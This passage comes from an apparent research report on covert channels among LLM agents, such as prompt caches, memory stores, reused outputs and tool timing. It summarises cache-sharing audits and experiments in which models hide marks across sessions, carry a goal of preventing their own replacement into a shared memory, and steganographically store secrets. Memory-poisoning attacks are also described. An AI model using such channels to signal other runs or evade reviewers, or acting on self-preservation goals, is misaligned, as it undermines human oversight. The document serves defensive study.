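| Tool server | Any tool call | Any run connected to the same server | Until a restart, or longer | The request and the reply | From 1 bit to a whole database |
| Outside service | Posts, queries and account changes | Anyone with access | Depends on the service | The request and the reply | From 1 bit to full documents |
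| Reused output | An earlier model call | A later model call | As long as anyone keeps the text | The text, often without its origin | Thousands of bits per page |
| Order and timing of tool calls | The model | Anyone who sees the log or receives the calls | A moment, or as long as the log | The order yes, the timing only with timestamps | 15 bits for the order of eight calls |
| Training on transcripts | The developer | Every user of the later model | The life of the model | No | Unknown |

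The entries for prompt caches and provider-held state are based on vendors' documentation. Most of the others depend on how the operator has set up the agent. The capacities are rough estimates of how much a cooperating sender could convey.

### Prompt caches

Agents such as Codex resend the whole conversation with every request, so they would be slower and more expensive without a prompt cache. OpenAI caches by default and discounts reused input by up to 95%. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, developers have to request caching for ordinary calls, but it is always on for Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service.

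Both companies' caches change the speed and price of a response but not how the model generates it, and both companies report in each response how many input tokens came from the cache. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the price can reveal information, because what one run costs depends on what another run sent earlier. The token counts go to the scaffold, so the model receives them only if the scaffold passes them on or the agent can make its own requests. A log that keeps only messages and tool calls would omit these counts.

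Microsoft's *Prompt caching* gives the equivalent rules for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service.

| Provider | Shorter setting | Longer setting | Who has a separate cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | At least 12 hours | Each organisation, within each processing region |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes | 1 hour | Each organisation, and on some platforms each workspace |
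| Microsoft Azure | 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, at most an hour after last use | At most 24 hours | Each Azure subscription |

OpenAI may keep cache entries longer than the minimum, up to 24 hours, and customers cannot clear the cache by hand. Anthropic's five-minute cache lifetime restarts each time a request uses the entry, so an agent that calls the model every few minutes can keep an entry in the cache all day.

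Separate runs in one organisation share a cache by default whenever their prompts begin identically. On its own interface and on Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic limits this sharing to a workspace, which is a subdivision of a customer's account. On Amazon Bedrock, the whole organisation shares a cache. Anthropic automatically creates a Claude Code workspace when a member of an organisation first signs in with a developer account, so colleagues who all sign in this way probably still share one cache.

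OpenAI advises companies that serve many customers to give each customer a cache key, partly to stop one customer from submitting likely prompts and watching for cache hits. Its documentation is a little unclear about what the key does, since one passage says it separates "cache reuse" while others refer to separate "cache accounting". If only the accounting were separate, token counts would no longer reveal a cache hit, but a faster response still might. The documentation doesn't resolve this, which is one reason researchers have audited live services by timing their responses.

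### Conversation state held by the provider

Providers also store conversations so that developers do not have to resend them. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and that a later request can continue from it by giving its identifier. A conversation object, which holds messages, tool calls and tool outputs, has no 30-day limit, and a developer can keep using it "across sessions, devices, or jobs".

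Separate runs share this state only if the scaffold gives them the same identifier. When it does, a log of what the scaffold sent may contain only one new message and an identifier, even though the model received the entire history. The operator can still look up the saved responses at OpenAI, so a complete log should record the identifiers.

If a developer turns storage off, the scaffold has to carry the state instead, as Codex's scaffold does with its encrypted reasoning and compacted history. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default and can automatically compact a conversation once it passes a set length. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a separate service that compacts a conversation on request without storing any state itself.

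An operator who cannot read these items can at least log their size, which limits how much they can carry.

Models also differ in how much earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. By default, Anthropic keeps reasoning from earlier turns on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and on every Fable and Mythos model. Some older Claude models lose it when the user sends a new message. Changing the model can therefore change which earlier reasoning is available to an agent, even if the visible conversation stays the same.

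Anthropic also stores files for its customers. A program can list the files in a workspace, so runs in the same workspace can presumably find each other's files unless the operator restricts access. A reviewer who checks only the developer's computer would miss these files.

### Memory stores and instruction files

A memory store keeps facts and notes for later sessions. Many stores use a vector index, which represents each text as a list of numbers and retrieves the texts whose numbers are closest to those of a query. If the model saves a memory through a tool call, the text appears in the log. If the scaffold saves it in the background, the text may not appear in the log until a later search retrieves it. Runs for the same user or project normally share a store, but whether different users share an index depends on the product.

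Kemmerer's advice to split resources into attributes is useful here. Suppose one index holds two clients' notes, and the software picks the ten closest entries before removing those the searching client may not read. A client who gets only seven results can infer that the other client has three entries on the same subject, but can't see what they contain.

Some memory systems also change the form of what they store. *MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores memories as plain text, cached activations (intermediate results of the model's computation) or model weights, and can convert them from one form to another. For example, it can turn rules that a user stated in several conversations into cached activations, which a reviewer can't read as they could the text. MemOS attaches a record of origin and version to each memory, which should help the reviewer if the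 record survives the conversion.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which instructions hidden in a website or document got into the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Starting a new conversation would not have stopped this, because the instructions were in the memory store.

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md save the user from repeating the same rules in every session. By default, everyone who runs an agent on the same copy of a project shares these files. An agent with permission to edit the project can usually edit them too, and so change the instructions for later agents. The log of the first run would show the edit, but a log of a later run that begins with the user's first message would not show the file, because the scaffold loads it before that message.

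### Files, package caches, tools and outside services

A coding agent needs a working directory, and everything in it can carry state, including file names, sizes and modification times. Version-control software such as Git adds a history, so text that an agent deletes from a file may still be readable in an earlier version. Runs in the same directory share all of this by default, while runs in separate copies share changes only after one uploads them to a common repository and another downloads them.

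Many operators start each run in a fresh container, an isolated environment that they discard afterwards. Discarding it removes the working directory but often leaves the package cache, which stores downloaded software for reuse. Tools such as pip and npm keep a cache for each user account. Companies often add a central cache for all their machines, and fresh containers commonly use it. The log shows the installation command and perhaps that the package was already in the cache.

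If runs can only download packages from a shared cache, they can learn little from it beyond whether someone has already fetched a particular package. If they can also upload packages, the cache is a shared file store, and agents used such a cache to pass messages in an incident described later. Web caches are similar but usually allow only downloads.

A tool server is a program that gives agents access to something like a browser or a database. It may keep logins, open pages and unfinished jobs between calls, none of which has to appear in its replies. Runs share this state if they connect to the same server, but not if the scaffold starts a new server for each run. A browser that only one run can use at a time closely resembles Kemmerer's file locks, because a refused request reveals that another run is using it.

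Agents also leave support tickets, comments, calendar entries, search histories and other traces on services that the operator does not control. The log shows the agent's requests and the service's responses, but not what the service stored. Anyone with access to the service could read these traces, which for a public page means everyone. One of the later incidents involved a wiki.

### Reused outputs, order and timing

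Reingestion, the return of a model's earlier output as input to a later call, is the most visible route in the table. For example, a subagent's summary goes into the main agent's prompt, or an agent opens a file and reads a code comment that another agent wrote. The text appears in the transcript, but often without any sign that a model wrote it. The scaffold or a shared file can also carry it between separate runs. A reviewer can read every word and still miss a second meaning that another copy of the model would recognise. Researchers have tested this possibility in the laboratory.

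Messages can also carry information without any unusual content. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists timing, size, number, rate and order as properties that can leak data. A transcript preserves the order of tool calls, but preserves their timing only if the scaffold adds timestamps. An agent in one run does not normally see the logs of other runs.

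Two programs that compete for a resource can communicate through timing, without sending a message. On Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, one programmer recalls concluding that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". Kemmerer calculated the speed of such a channel when two programs take turns on one processor and the sender varies the length of its turns. With a switching time of one millisecond and a clock accurate to one microsecond, the sender could pass 998 bits per second at one bit per turn. Eight bits per turn raised this to 6,369 bits per second, but 16 lowered it to 243, because each extra bit doubles the longest turn the sender may need.

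These figures assume that no other programs are running on the machine. Model calls take far longer and vary in duration, so agents that signalled through delays would probably reach only a tiny fraction of these rates.

### Training on earlier transcripts

Companies train on transcripts to improve their models. If an agent's output ends up in the training data, it can influence every user of the next model, and no later log would show where the influence came from. OpenAI does not train on data that customers send through its API unless they explicitly consent. But an operator that trains a model on its own agents' logs creates this channel. Inspecting the design does not reveal the channel's capacity, which depends on what the model retains.

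A matrix for today's agents can usually leave out changes to the weights during a task. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that are exceptions, such as Titans, which updates some of its parameters while in use. Such a model needs a row for its weights, with an M for every call. Two customers could share the updates unless the operator gives each of them a separate copy or resets the weights in between.

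### An indirect path from a client's file to the prompt cache

Suppose an accounting firm runs agents for two clients, Arden and Birch, through one OpenAI organisation and without separate cache keys. Every prompt for Arden begins with the firm's long standard instructions, followed by a profile file that says whether Arden is under investigation. Birch's agent has no access to the file. In the matrix, the operations look like this:

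| Attribute | Update Arden's profile | Start an Arden run | Start a Birch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of Arden's profile | M | R | (R) |
| Entries in the prompt cache | | R, M | R, M |

Only the R in brackets is indirect. Starting a Birch run reads the cache, because OpenAI looks for a matching opening. Starting an Arden run modifies the cache, and what it adds depends on the profile. By Kemmerer's rule, a Birch run indirectly reads the profile.

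The analyst now has to check whether this could happen in practice. Both sides use the same cache, and a change to Arden's profile changes the entry that the next Arden run creates. Birch's side could detect this only if it can choose the opening of its own prompt and can either see the token counts or measure the delay. If the firm's scaffold writes every opening and hides the counts, Birch learns nothing useful. But a potential channel exists if Birch's agent can send its own requests.

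Even then, Birch would have to reproduce the opening exactly, including at least 1,024 tokens of visible text. That is very hard for a stranger but easy for someone who knows everything except one detail. A hit would then confirm that detail, while a miss would be weaker evidence because the entry might have expired or be on another machine. Birch's request also creates an entry, so a second attempt with the same text might hit only the entry Birch created.

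A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Two cooperating agents could send more than that because OpenAI reports how much of the opening matched. In its default mode, the system checks up to 74 possible end points. Counting a complete miss, that gives up to 75 outcomes, or about 6.2 bits per request.

The firm can break the path at either resource. It could use a separate organisation for each client, so that clients no longer share a cache. It could also tell OpenAI to cache only the standard instructions, so that the profile would still reach the model but not the cache.

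### Routes that nobody uses and routes that nobody lists

An entry in the matrix shows that information could take a route, but not that any agent has sent anything along it, so inspection tends to overstate the danger. Gligor reports on automated tools that search specifications for forbidden flows of information. On one secure operating system, such a tool flagged 68 suspicious flows, but only 14 led to covert channels. In a program of about 20 lines, another tool flagged 117, and all but one were false alarms. Kemmerer's method relies more on the analyst to separate real channels from false alarms, and the analyst may also get it wrong.

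Omissions are the more serious problem. Kemmerer wrote that his matrix increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. Gligor's handbook compares a matrix built from the reference manuals for a version of UNIX, covering three variables, with an automated analysis of the source code. Relying on the manuals had led the analyst to miss about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

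The comparison covers only three variables in one system from the 1980s, but it is a bad sign for anyone who relies on vendors' documentation today. Outsiders generally cannot read the source code of OpenAI's or Anthropic's caches. Software between the user and the vendor can also affect caching. Anthropic notes, for example, that when Claude Code's requests pass through a gateway, what stays cached depends on how the gateway treats certain markers.

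Gligor adds that code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance often has no formal specification because its designers consider it irrelevant to security. Agents have plenty of such code. For example, Claude Code stores session logs as files on the developer's computer, so a later agent with access to those files can read the earlier transcript.

An analyst who listed only places that hold data would also overlook usage limits. Providers cap how many tokens a customer may send per minute, and OpenAI counts cached tokens towards the cap. If two runs share an allowance, one can use it up, and the other will get an error or have to wait. This is the same kind of channel as the full file table in Secure Xenix.

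## Measurements on live services: prompt caches shared between users

Customers cannot inspect a provider's prompt cache, but they can use response times to test whether it is shared between customers. A prompt gets a faster answer if its opening is already in the cache, so a tester can send a prompt from one account and check whether a second account then gets a faster answer to a prompt with the same opening.

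### Why a cached opening saves time

A language model processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. During prefill it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which OpenAI describes as letting the model refer back to earlier tokens. In the models behind most chat services, these numbers depend only on the token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, and a server that has stored them can skip that part of prefill.

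Changing one word near the start of a prompt prevents a cache match for everything after it. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, splits each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a code computed from its own tokens and the previous block's label. It then reuses the longest run of matching blocks from the start of the prompt.

A cache hit makes the first token arrive sooner but has little effect on the speed of the rest. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for 1,024 cached tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096, using a small model on one GPU. These figures don't apply to other services, because the strength of the signal depends on the length of the prefix, the size of the model, the load and the hardware (*CacheSolidarity*, 2026).

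### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They controlled both accounts in every test. The "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long, to fill the cache. The "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. It asked for a one-token answer, so the response time was the time to the first token. For comparison, they timed random prompts that nobody had sent before.

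If a provider has no cache, or doesn't share one between the two accounts, both kinds of prompt are new to it and the two sets of response times should look alike. Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times for each kind of prompt and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which plots the share of responses that have arrived by each moment and finds the largest gap between the two curves. They counted a difference as real only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests.

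The tests began with one account repeating its own prompt, then repeating it with a different ending. The third test involved two users in the same organisation, and the fourth involved two unrelated accounts. A provider moved to the next test only if it had shown caching in the previous one.

Tests detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers and sharing across all users at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to a model that turns text into lists of numbers, not to a chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation. Both companies had already documented this, which suggests that the test works.

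These figures are now out of date. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its model before the paper was published.

A negative result in this audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's responses indicated cache hits, yet the test found no difference in its response times. The timing signal was also weaker for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

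Gu and colleagues could tell whether someone had sent a known text, but they failed to extract an unknown one. Extraction requires an attacker to guess the next token, check whether the cached match gets longer, and repeat, but the researchers could not reliably detect one extra cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much because each guess put the attacker's own text into the cache.

### Gateways that merge their customers

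A gateway that sells access to many providers' models may use a single account with each provider. A provider that keeps organisations strictly apart can then still treat all of the gateway's customers as one organisation.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this on OpenRouter, a large gateway, in November and December 2025. The study compared three routes to each provider: a direct connection, OpenRouter with its own credentials, and OpenRouter with each customer's credentials. It covered one model at each of three providers and took 250 pairs of measurements per arrangement. Fahey timed the responses and also read the cached-token counts that some of them contain.

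| Provider | Sharing between accounts, direct | Through OpenRouter's credentials | Through customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | None found | 100% of probes, by token count | None found |
| Fireworks | None found | Clear difference in timing | None found |
| OpenAI | None found | 4.8% of probes, by token count | None found |

The OpenAI result does not meet Fahey's rule, which requires hits on more than half of the probes. But the prompts were random letters, so even 12 hits in 250 are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the leak was probably real but rare. The paper is also inconsistent about the lowest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference) for direct connections between accounts. Its text gives 0.13, while its table gives 0.0083 for Groq. Both values are far above the threshold of one in 100 million, so the discrepancy does not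 change the conclusion.

Timing was a poor indicator of cache hits at Groq. On the direct connection, prompts that should have hit the cache took longer on average than new ones, although the token counts showed that caching worked.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) followed with a larger audit based on token counts. Its basic test has four requests. Alice sends a long random prompt, Bob sends the same prompt from another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If the two accounts share a cache, the service reports cached tokens for the second and third requests; otherwise, it reports them only for the third. The third request checks that caching works at all, and the fourth checks that the service doesn't report hits for everything.

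They ran this test on five open-source gateway programs, none of which ties a customer to a particular provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, every program let one detect the other's prompt, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

They listed 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter and found caches shared between accounts on 12 of them. These 12 models accounted for about a third of the traffic on the list. Of the rest, one showed no sharing, 11 gave no clear answer, and four were not tested. Because they used only one pair of accounts, the results do not show how often two arbitrary customers would share a cache, but they do show that the problem Fahey reported in November 2025 still existed the following summer.

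Sun and colleagues also succeeded at extraction, under very favourable conditions. Through one commercial gateway, they recovered eight words that a second account had sent, choosing each from four known options. Recovering these 16 bits took 128 requests, or 258 with the control runs. The gateway reported cached tokens one by one, so they did not need timing measurements. They calculate that the same procedure would need 98,370 requests if each word had 2,048 options. An attacker guessing freely written text would face far more options.

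### Leaks between customers and signals between agents

All three audits tested whether one customer's activity can leak to another. The researchers owned both accounts, so they observed no theft of real data, and they did not look for agents that exchange messages.

In one respect, though, the tests resemble deliberate signalling more than snooping, because the receiving account already knew most of the text that the other account had sent. A real snoop has to guess that text, including the first thousand or so tokens. Guessing is easier with coding agents, because their prompts open with long public instructions. Sun and colleagues examined 17 such openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens. Two cooperating agents would not have to guess, since they could agree on a text beforehand. The audits therefore show that accounts with a shared cache could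 exchange signals, but not that any model has tried to.

*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a deliberate channel. Some image generators have a cache that reuses earlier work when a new prompt resembles an old one. A sender leaves a prompt in this cache, and a receiver who shares a list of special words with the sender checks for it later. A fast response could come from a stranger's similar prompt. That wouldn't matter to a snoop who only wants to know whether anyone sent a text, but the receiver has to know that the sender did, so it also looks for a marker in the resulting image. The researchers designed this scheme themselves, so it is not evidence that models would invent one.

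### Rough capacities

Gu and colleagues did not publish error rates at a fixed cut-off, so their data give only a rough minimum capacity. With 250 response times in each set, a difference passes their threshold only if the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is at least about 27 percentage points. A receiver who puts the cut-off at that gap would be right about 64% of the time on an even mix of hits and misses, which gives at least 0.05 bits per probe. The other rows below use similar arithmetic. The rows based on token counts assume that the service never reports a hit for a new prompt.

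| Signal | What the receiver can tell | Bits per probe | Probes for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, weakest gap that passed in 2024 | Right about 64% of the time | At least 0.05 | Up to about 2,500 |
| Timing, Fireworks through OpenRouter | Right about 68% of the time | At least 0.1 | Up to about 1,300 |
| Token count, OpenAI through OpenRouter | Sees 4.8% of the sender's prompts | 0.026 | About 5,000 |
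| Token count, Groq through OpenRouter | Sees all of them | About 1 | About 128 |
| Timing, Sun and Xiao's laboratory server | Right at least 99% of the time | At least 0.92 | Up to about 140 |

A probe can involve many requests. For the OpenAI and Azure models, Gu and colleagues had to send the victim's prompt 25 times before they detected any sharing. Sun and Xiao needed between 4 and 176 requests for each reading. The estimates also assume that every probe gives a yes-or-no result with independent errors, so they ignore anything the receiver could learn from how much of a prompt matched.

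### What each remedy closes and costs

A separate cache for each customer stops customers from reading each other's cache state, provided that every program between the customer and the provider preserves the separation. Separation adds a lot to the cost of running agents. Gu and colleagues had expected it to add little, because different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings, which may be true of ordinary chat. Sun and colleagues modelled 5,713 requests that each began with a public agent prompt, and found that complete separation multiplied the cost by 2.3 to 3.1. Sharing only the verified public opening and separating everything after it raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5%. In a different test, *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that separate caches made users of a 14-billion-parameter model wait 44 to 46% longer for the first token.

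A gateway may not be able to obtain enough separate caches. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's customers cannot create extra organisations themselves, and Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenAI's cache keys might help. In a small test through one gateway, customers with the same key shared cached tokens in all three trials, and customers with different keys shared them in none. This partly shows what the keys separate, which OpenAI's documentation leaves open. However, the test did not cover timing, and OpenAI could change how the key works, since it documents the key as a way to direct requests rather than as a security barrier.

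Another remedy is to delay each hit until it looks like a miss. The customer loses the speed, but the provider still saves computing time. Sun and Xiao showed that this fails on servers that start the next piece of work as soon as they can. A hit lets every request waiting behind it start sooner, so an attacker can time those requests instead. Even assuming the hit itself was perfectly disguised, they found that a single probe gave an advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) of 0.96 to 0.99. Adding random delays to every response reduced the advantage to 0.1, but the delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds.

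Sun and Xiao tested only laboratory servers, so the numbers may differ on commercial ones. They also proved, more generally, that if customers within ordinary rate limits cannot detect one another's cached text, they cannot benefit from it either, and only the provider keeps the savings.

To limit the slowdown, Yan and Zhang's Mirage delays responses only when an account tries several continuations of the same sensitive opening. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the first token of a delayed response took 418 milliseconds instead of about 150, while an ordinary first visit kept its normal speed. The success rates of three published attacks fell to 0.4% or less. By default, however, Mirage doesn't delay the first guess. This is a reasonable compromise when the secret is a long password, but not when it is a yes-or-no answer that a single guess can reveal.

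Yan and Zhang estimate the remaining leak at no more than 0.06 bits per delayed probe. They based this on how well one statistical classifier could separate hits from misses, so a better classifier might find a larger leak. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but it leaves the server's schedule unchanged, so requests behind a hit should still finish early.

Turning the cache off closes the channel completely, but few agent operators would pay the extra cost. At Anthropic's current rates for Claude Fable 5.2, 100,000 tokens of repeated prompt cost 2 cents when read from the cache and 80 cents without it. The operator would pay that difference on almost every call.

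The measures that separate customers do not separate two agents working for the same customer, so the operator has to do that. vLLM accepts a salt with each request, an extra value that becomes part of the cache label, and only requests with the same salt can share cached entries. If each run had a different salt, an agent could still reuse the cache of its own growing conversation but could not use the cache to detect what another run had sent.

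## Laboratory experiments: state carried by memory stores and reused outputs

Even with separate caches, one run can read what another run wrote in a file, ticket or saved note. In 2026 several groups tested how well models can use such text to carry state. In nearly all of these experiments a person set up the channel, so the results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they do unasked.

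### Implicit memory

*Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses the term "implicit memory" for a model's ability to hide state in its own output and recover it when that output returns as input. In the paper's main example, a user asks a coding assistant for a program and later asks for changes to it in a new session. The second prompt contains the program and anything the model hid in it. The second session may involve a different user, a different model, or both.

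If the scaffold supplies no stored memory, only the first call's output can reach the second, so the channel depends on reingestion. An operator could close the channel by keeping all model-written text out of later prompts, but that is hardly practical. Salem and colleagues cite an audit of 900,000 new web pages from April 2025, in which 74.2% contained AI-generated material. Models must therefore often read text written by AI, but the figure does not measure how often a model reads its own.

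A model can reliably add to this kind of memory but cannot reliably delete from it. Suppose it hides mark A in a document, then adds mark B in a later session. If it next receives a copy with only A, the copy may predate B, or the model may have deleted B from it. The model can't tell which, so a missing mark is ambiguous. It could add a third mark to cancel B, but anyone who opened an older copy would not see the cancellation.

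The workable rule is to keep every mark found and only add new ones. Eight yes-or-no marks can represent 256 states, but under this rule each mark can change only once, so the memory can change at most eight times. A hidden count of past sessions is only a minimum, because some sessions may have started from an old copy of the memory.

Salem and colleagues distinguish induced implicit memory, which someone creates through a prompt or training, from "organic" memory, which a model would develop by itself. They suspect that organic memory could arise where a model repeatedly revises its own work and performs better if it carries information forward. But they write, "We do not claim this occurs in today's models." They also judge that current models have not reached this stage, though they report no experiment that looked for it.

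### What prompted and fine-tuned models could carry

To demonstrate induced memory, Salem and colleagues built what they call a time bomb. The model checks for eight signs that a business is in financial trouble, such as a lawsuit or missed wages, and records each one as a hidden mark in its answer. Once all eight marks are present, it recommends a fictional cryptocurrency.

The experiments used two setups. In the first, a system prompt explained the marks and told the model to maintain them covertly, as a dishonest company might when building a service on another company's model. The second used six small open-weight models trained to do the same without a special prompt. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the test questions.

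| Set-up | New signs recorded correctly | Old and new marks combined correctly | Recommended the coin when all marks were present | Recommended it too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, three models without reasoning | 13–26% | 27–31% | 75–100% | 13–29% |
| Prompt, four models with reasoning | 56–66% | 52–81% | 79–100% | 0–2% |
| Fine-tuning, six open-weight models | 78–82% | 89–91% | 90–98% | 1–2% |

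In the first two columns, an answer counts as correct only if all eight marks are right. When GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning recorded new signs, it got 95% of individual marks right but all eight right in only 66% of answers, about the rate expected if errors were independent.

The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and on, so it appears in both prompted groups. It combined old and new marks correctly 31% of the time with reasoning off and 81% with high reasoning. Fine-tuned models did better still, and even one with only 0.6 billion parameters kept more accurate marks than the best prompted model.

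These figures measure single steps. Salem and colleagues inserted random marks to stand for earlier sessions instead of passing a document through a real series of them. If each of seven handovers succeeded 81% of the time, all the marks would be right at the end in about 23% of cases, or about 51% at the best fine-tuned rate. Both estimates are rough, because a user might mention a problem again and restore a lost mark, and a false mark would make the recommendation come earlier.

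For comparison, the researchers trained clean models on the same ordinary data without the time bomb. On 10,000 ordinary examples, average loss (a measure of prediction error) differed by less than 1% between the clean and fine-tuned models, so a routine quality test would probably miss the hidden behaviour. The comparison does not measure how often a clean model carries marks between sessions, but there is no reason to expect one to recommend a coin that doesn't exist.

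Removing the marks with a simple text filter, or having another model paraphrase the text, erased the memory. The researchers then tried hiding information in broader choices about an answer's content. With this method, 95 of 100 answers were still correct after paraphrasing, compared with 98 before, but the researchers had told GPT-5.2 exactly which message to hide. In a set-up closer to the time bomb, it managed this harder method in only 18% of cases. Newer models may well do better, given how much reasoning helped with the simpler marks.

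### Goals and planted content in memory stores

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested a case between induced and spontaneous state. They used a system prompt to give one agent an improper goal, such as preventing its own replacement, in a session where it could not act on it. They then gave that agent's memory to a second agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task.

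Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the first agent saved the goal and the second acted on it in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% in a weaker version, where the prompt described what the first agent valued but included no improper goal and no instruction to save anything. When Das and colleagues removed the goal from the first agent's prompt as a control, propagation stopped.

Of the results in these experiments, the 18% comes closest to showing spontaneous state, because the model itself decided to write the note. But at least one of the value descriptions describes an agent that keeps notes because similar tasks will recur, which is a fairly strong hint. The researchers also chose the values, and they acknowledge that current models do not generally pursue such goals. The evidence for notes that agents left without such prompting comes from recorded incidents.

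When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, the first agent wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and 11% of runs still succeeded.

Two other groups supplied the stored content themselves. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) instructed models to hide made-up secrets in text bound for an agent's memory. They recovered the exact secret in a later session in about a fifth of 14,000 trials. Cisco's researchers found a flaw in Claude Code, which they named MemoryTrap. Content planted in the program's memory files could influence later sessions and other projects until Anthropic changed how the program treats those files. Neither result shows how often an agent would store hidden content during ordinary work.

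Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied how harmless information stored for one user of a shared agent can spoil another user's results. For example, a note that "revenue" means revenue before refunds could be right for one department and wrong for another. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, and someone who read the note might see nothing wrong with it.

Leaks between users can be fairly simple to fix. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic users in which searches of a shared store returned other users' entries. Splitting the store by user stopped this, and so did checking who owned each entry before using it.

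### The same data by different routes

Whether stored data leaks also depends on where an outsider can see the agent's output. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a common test for this, CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage). It traces data from the store through the agent's selection and processing to whatever an attacker can observe. Because an agent may use a private record without revealing it, CIPL compares the items the agent selected with those the attacker could recover.

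The researchers tested two agents with memory stores, one that searches a small set of documents, and one that passes data through a tool. In the tool agent, the attacker could see either the tool call's arguments or its result. They wrote 30 queries designed to extract the private data from each agent, and repeated the test five times with each of five models.

| Source and visible output | All selected items leaked | At least one leaked |
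|---|---|---|
| Memory, through answers or actions | 100% | 100% |
| Documents, through answers | 0–21% | 80–98% |
| Tool workflow, through call arguments | 26–100% | 27–100% |
| Tool workflow, through returned results | 36–100% | 37–100% |
| Tool workflow, with the extraction request removed | 0–7% | 0–7% |

The ranges cover the five models. The last row is the baseline, where the queries kept the same task but did not ask for the private data. Almost nothing leaked, so the high rates above it come from the attack, not from normal use of the tool. Huang and colleagues report this baseline only for the tool agent in their main results, so it is less clear how much the memory leak depends on the wording of the queries.

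The tool agent also gives the best evidence for the paper's main claim, because the task stayed the same while the visible output changed. With GPT-4o, all the selected data leaked through the call arguments in 49% of trials and through the returned results in 100%. The route doesn't always matter, since DeepSeek leaked nearly everything through either one.

The contrast between memory and documents is weaker evidence because the memory stores held 200 records and the document store only five, and the agents also differed in their tasks and in what counted as a leaked item. Both memory agents leaked everything in every trial with every model. This result probably reflects the agents' design, and it does not mean every deployed memory store is equally exposed.

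Giving an agent more private data did not necessarily make complete leaks more common. With one of the MiniMax models, raising the number of documents selected per query from two to four increased the share of trials with some leak from 95% to 100%, but the share in which everything leaked fell from 21% to 6%. The drop is partly because a complete leak now required an attacker to recover four items instead of two.

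Searching outputs for exact copies of private information missed some leaks. The researchers read 200 sampled outputs and found private information in 100 of them, including 12 that contained no exact copy of any item.

These were controlled agents facing deliberate extraction attempts, so the rates do not predict how often a deployed product leaks.

### What a web agent's choices reveal

An agent can reveal private information without stating it. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, studied agents that search the web for a user. Their simulated attacker added a reference link to a page the agent was reading, which led to a site the attacker controlled. The site had several resources on different subjects, and the agent's behaviour there suggested which subject its user cared about.

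Liang and colleagues call these behavioural covert channels. They are closer to side channels, because the agent is doing its job and does not intend to signal anything. The researchers compared six kinds of behaviour in a test with four possible subjects, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the attacker observed | Trials with a usable signal | Correct when there was one | Requests per probe | Rough bits per probe |
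|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which resource the agent chose | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Whether it made a request | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| How many requests it made | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| The timing of its requests | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| How much data it downloaded | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes four equally likely subjects and evenly spread errors, so the maximum is 2 bits. The agent's choice of resource conveyed fairly close to 2 bits with one request. Timing did poorly, as expected, because delays vary for many other reasons.

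Accuracy dropped quickly as the question became harder. The attacker was right 50% of the time with 16 clearly different subjects and 13% of the time with 16 overlapping ones, not far above the 6% expected from guessing. Narrowing the subject down through four levels of increasing detail gave 49% accuracy, compared with 14% when the attacker asked for the detailed answer at once.

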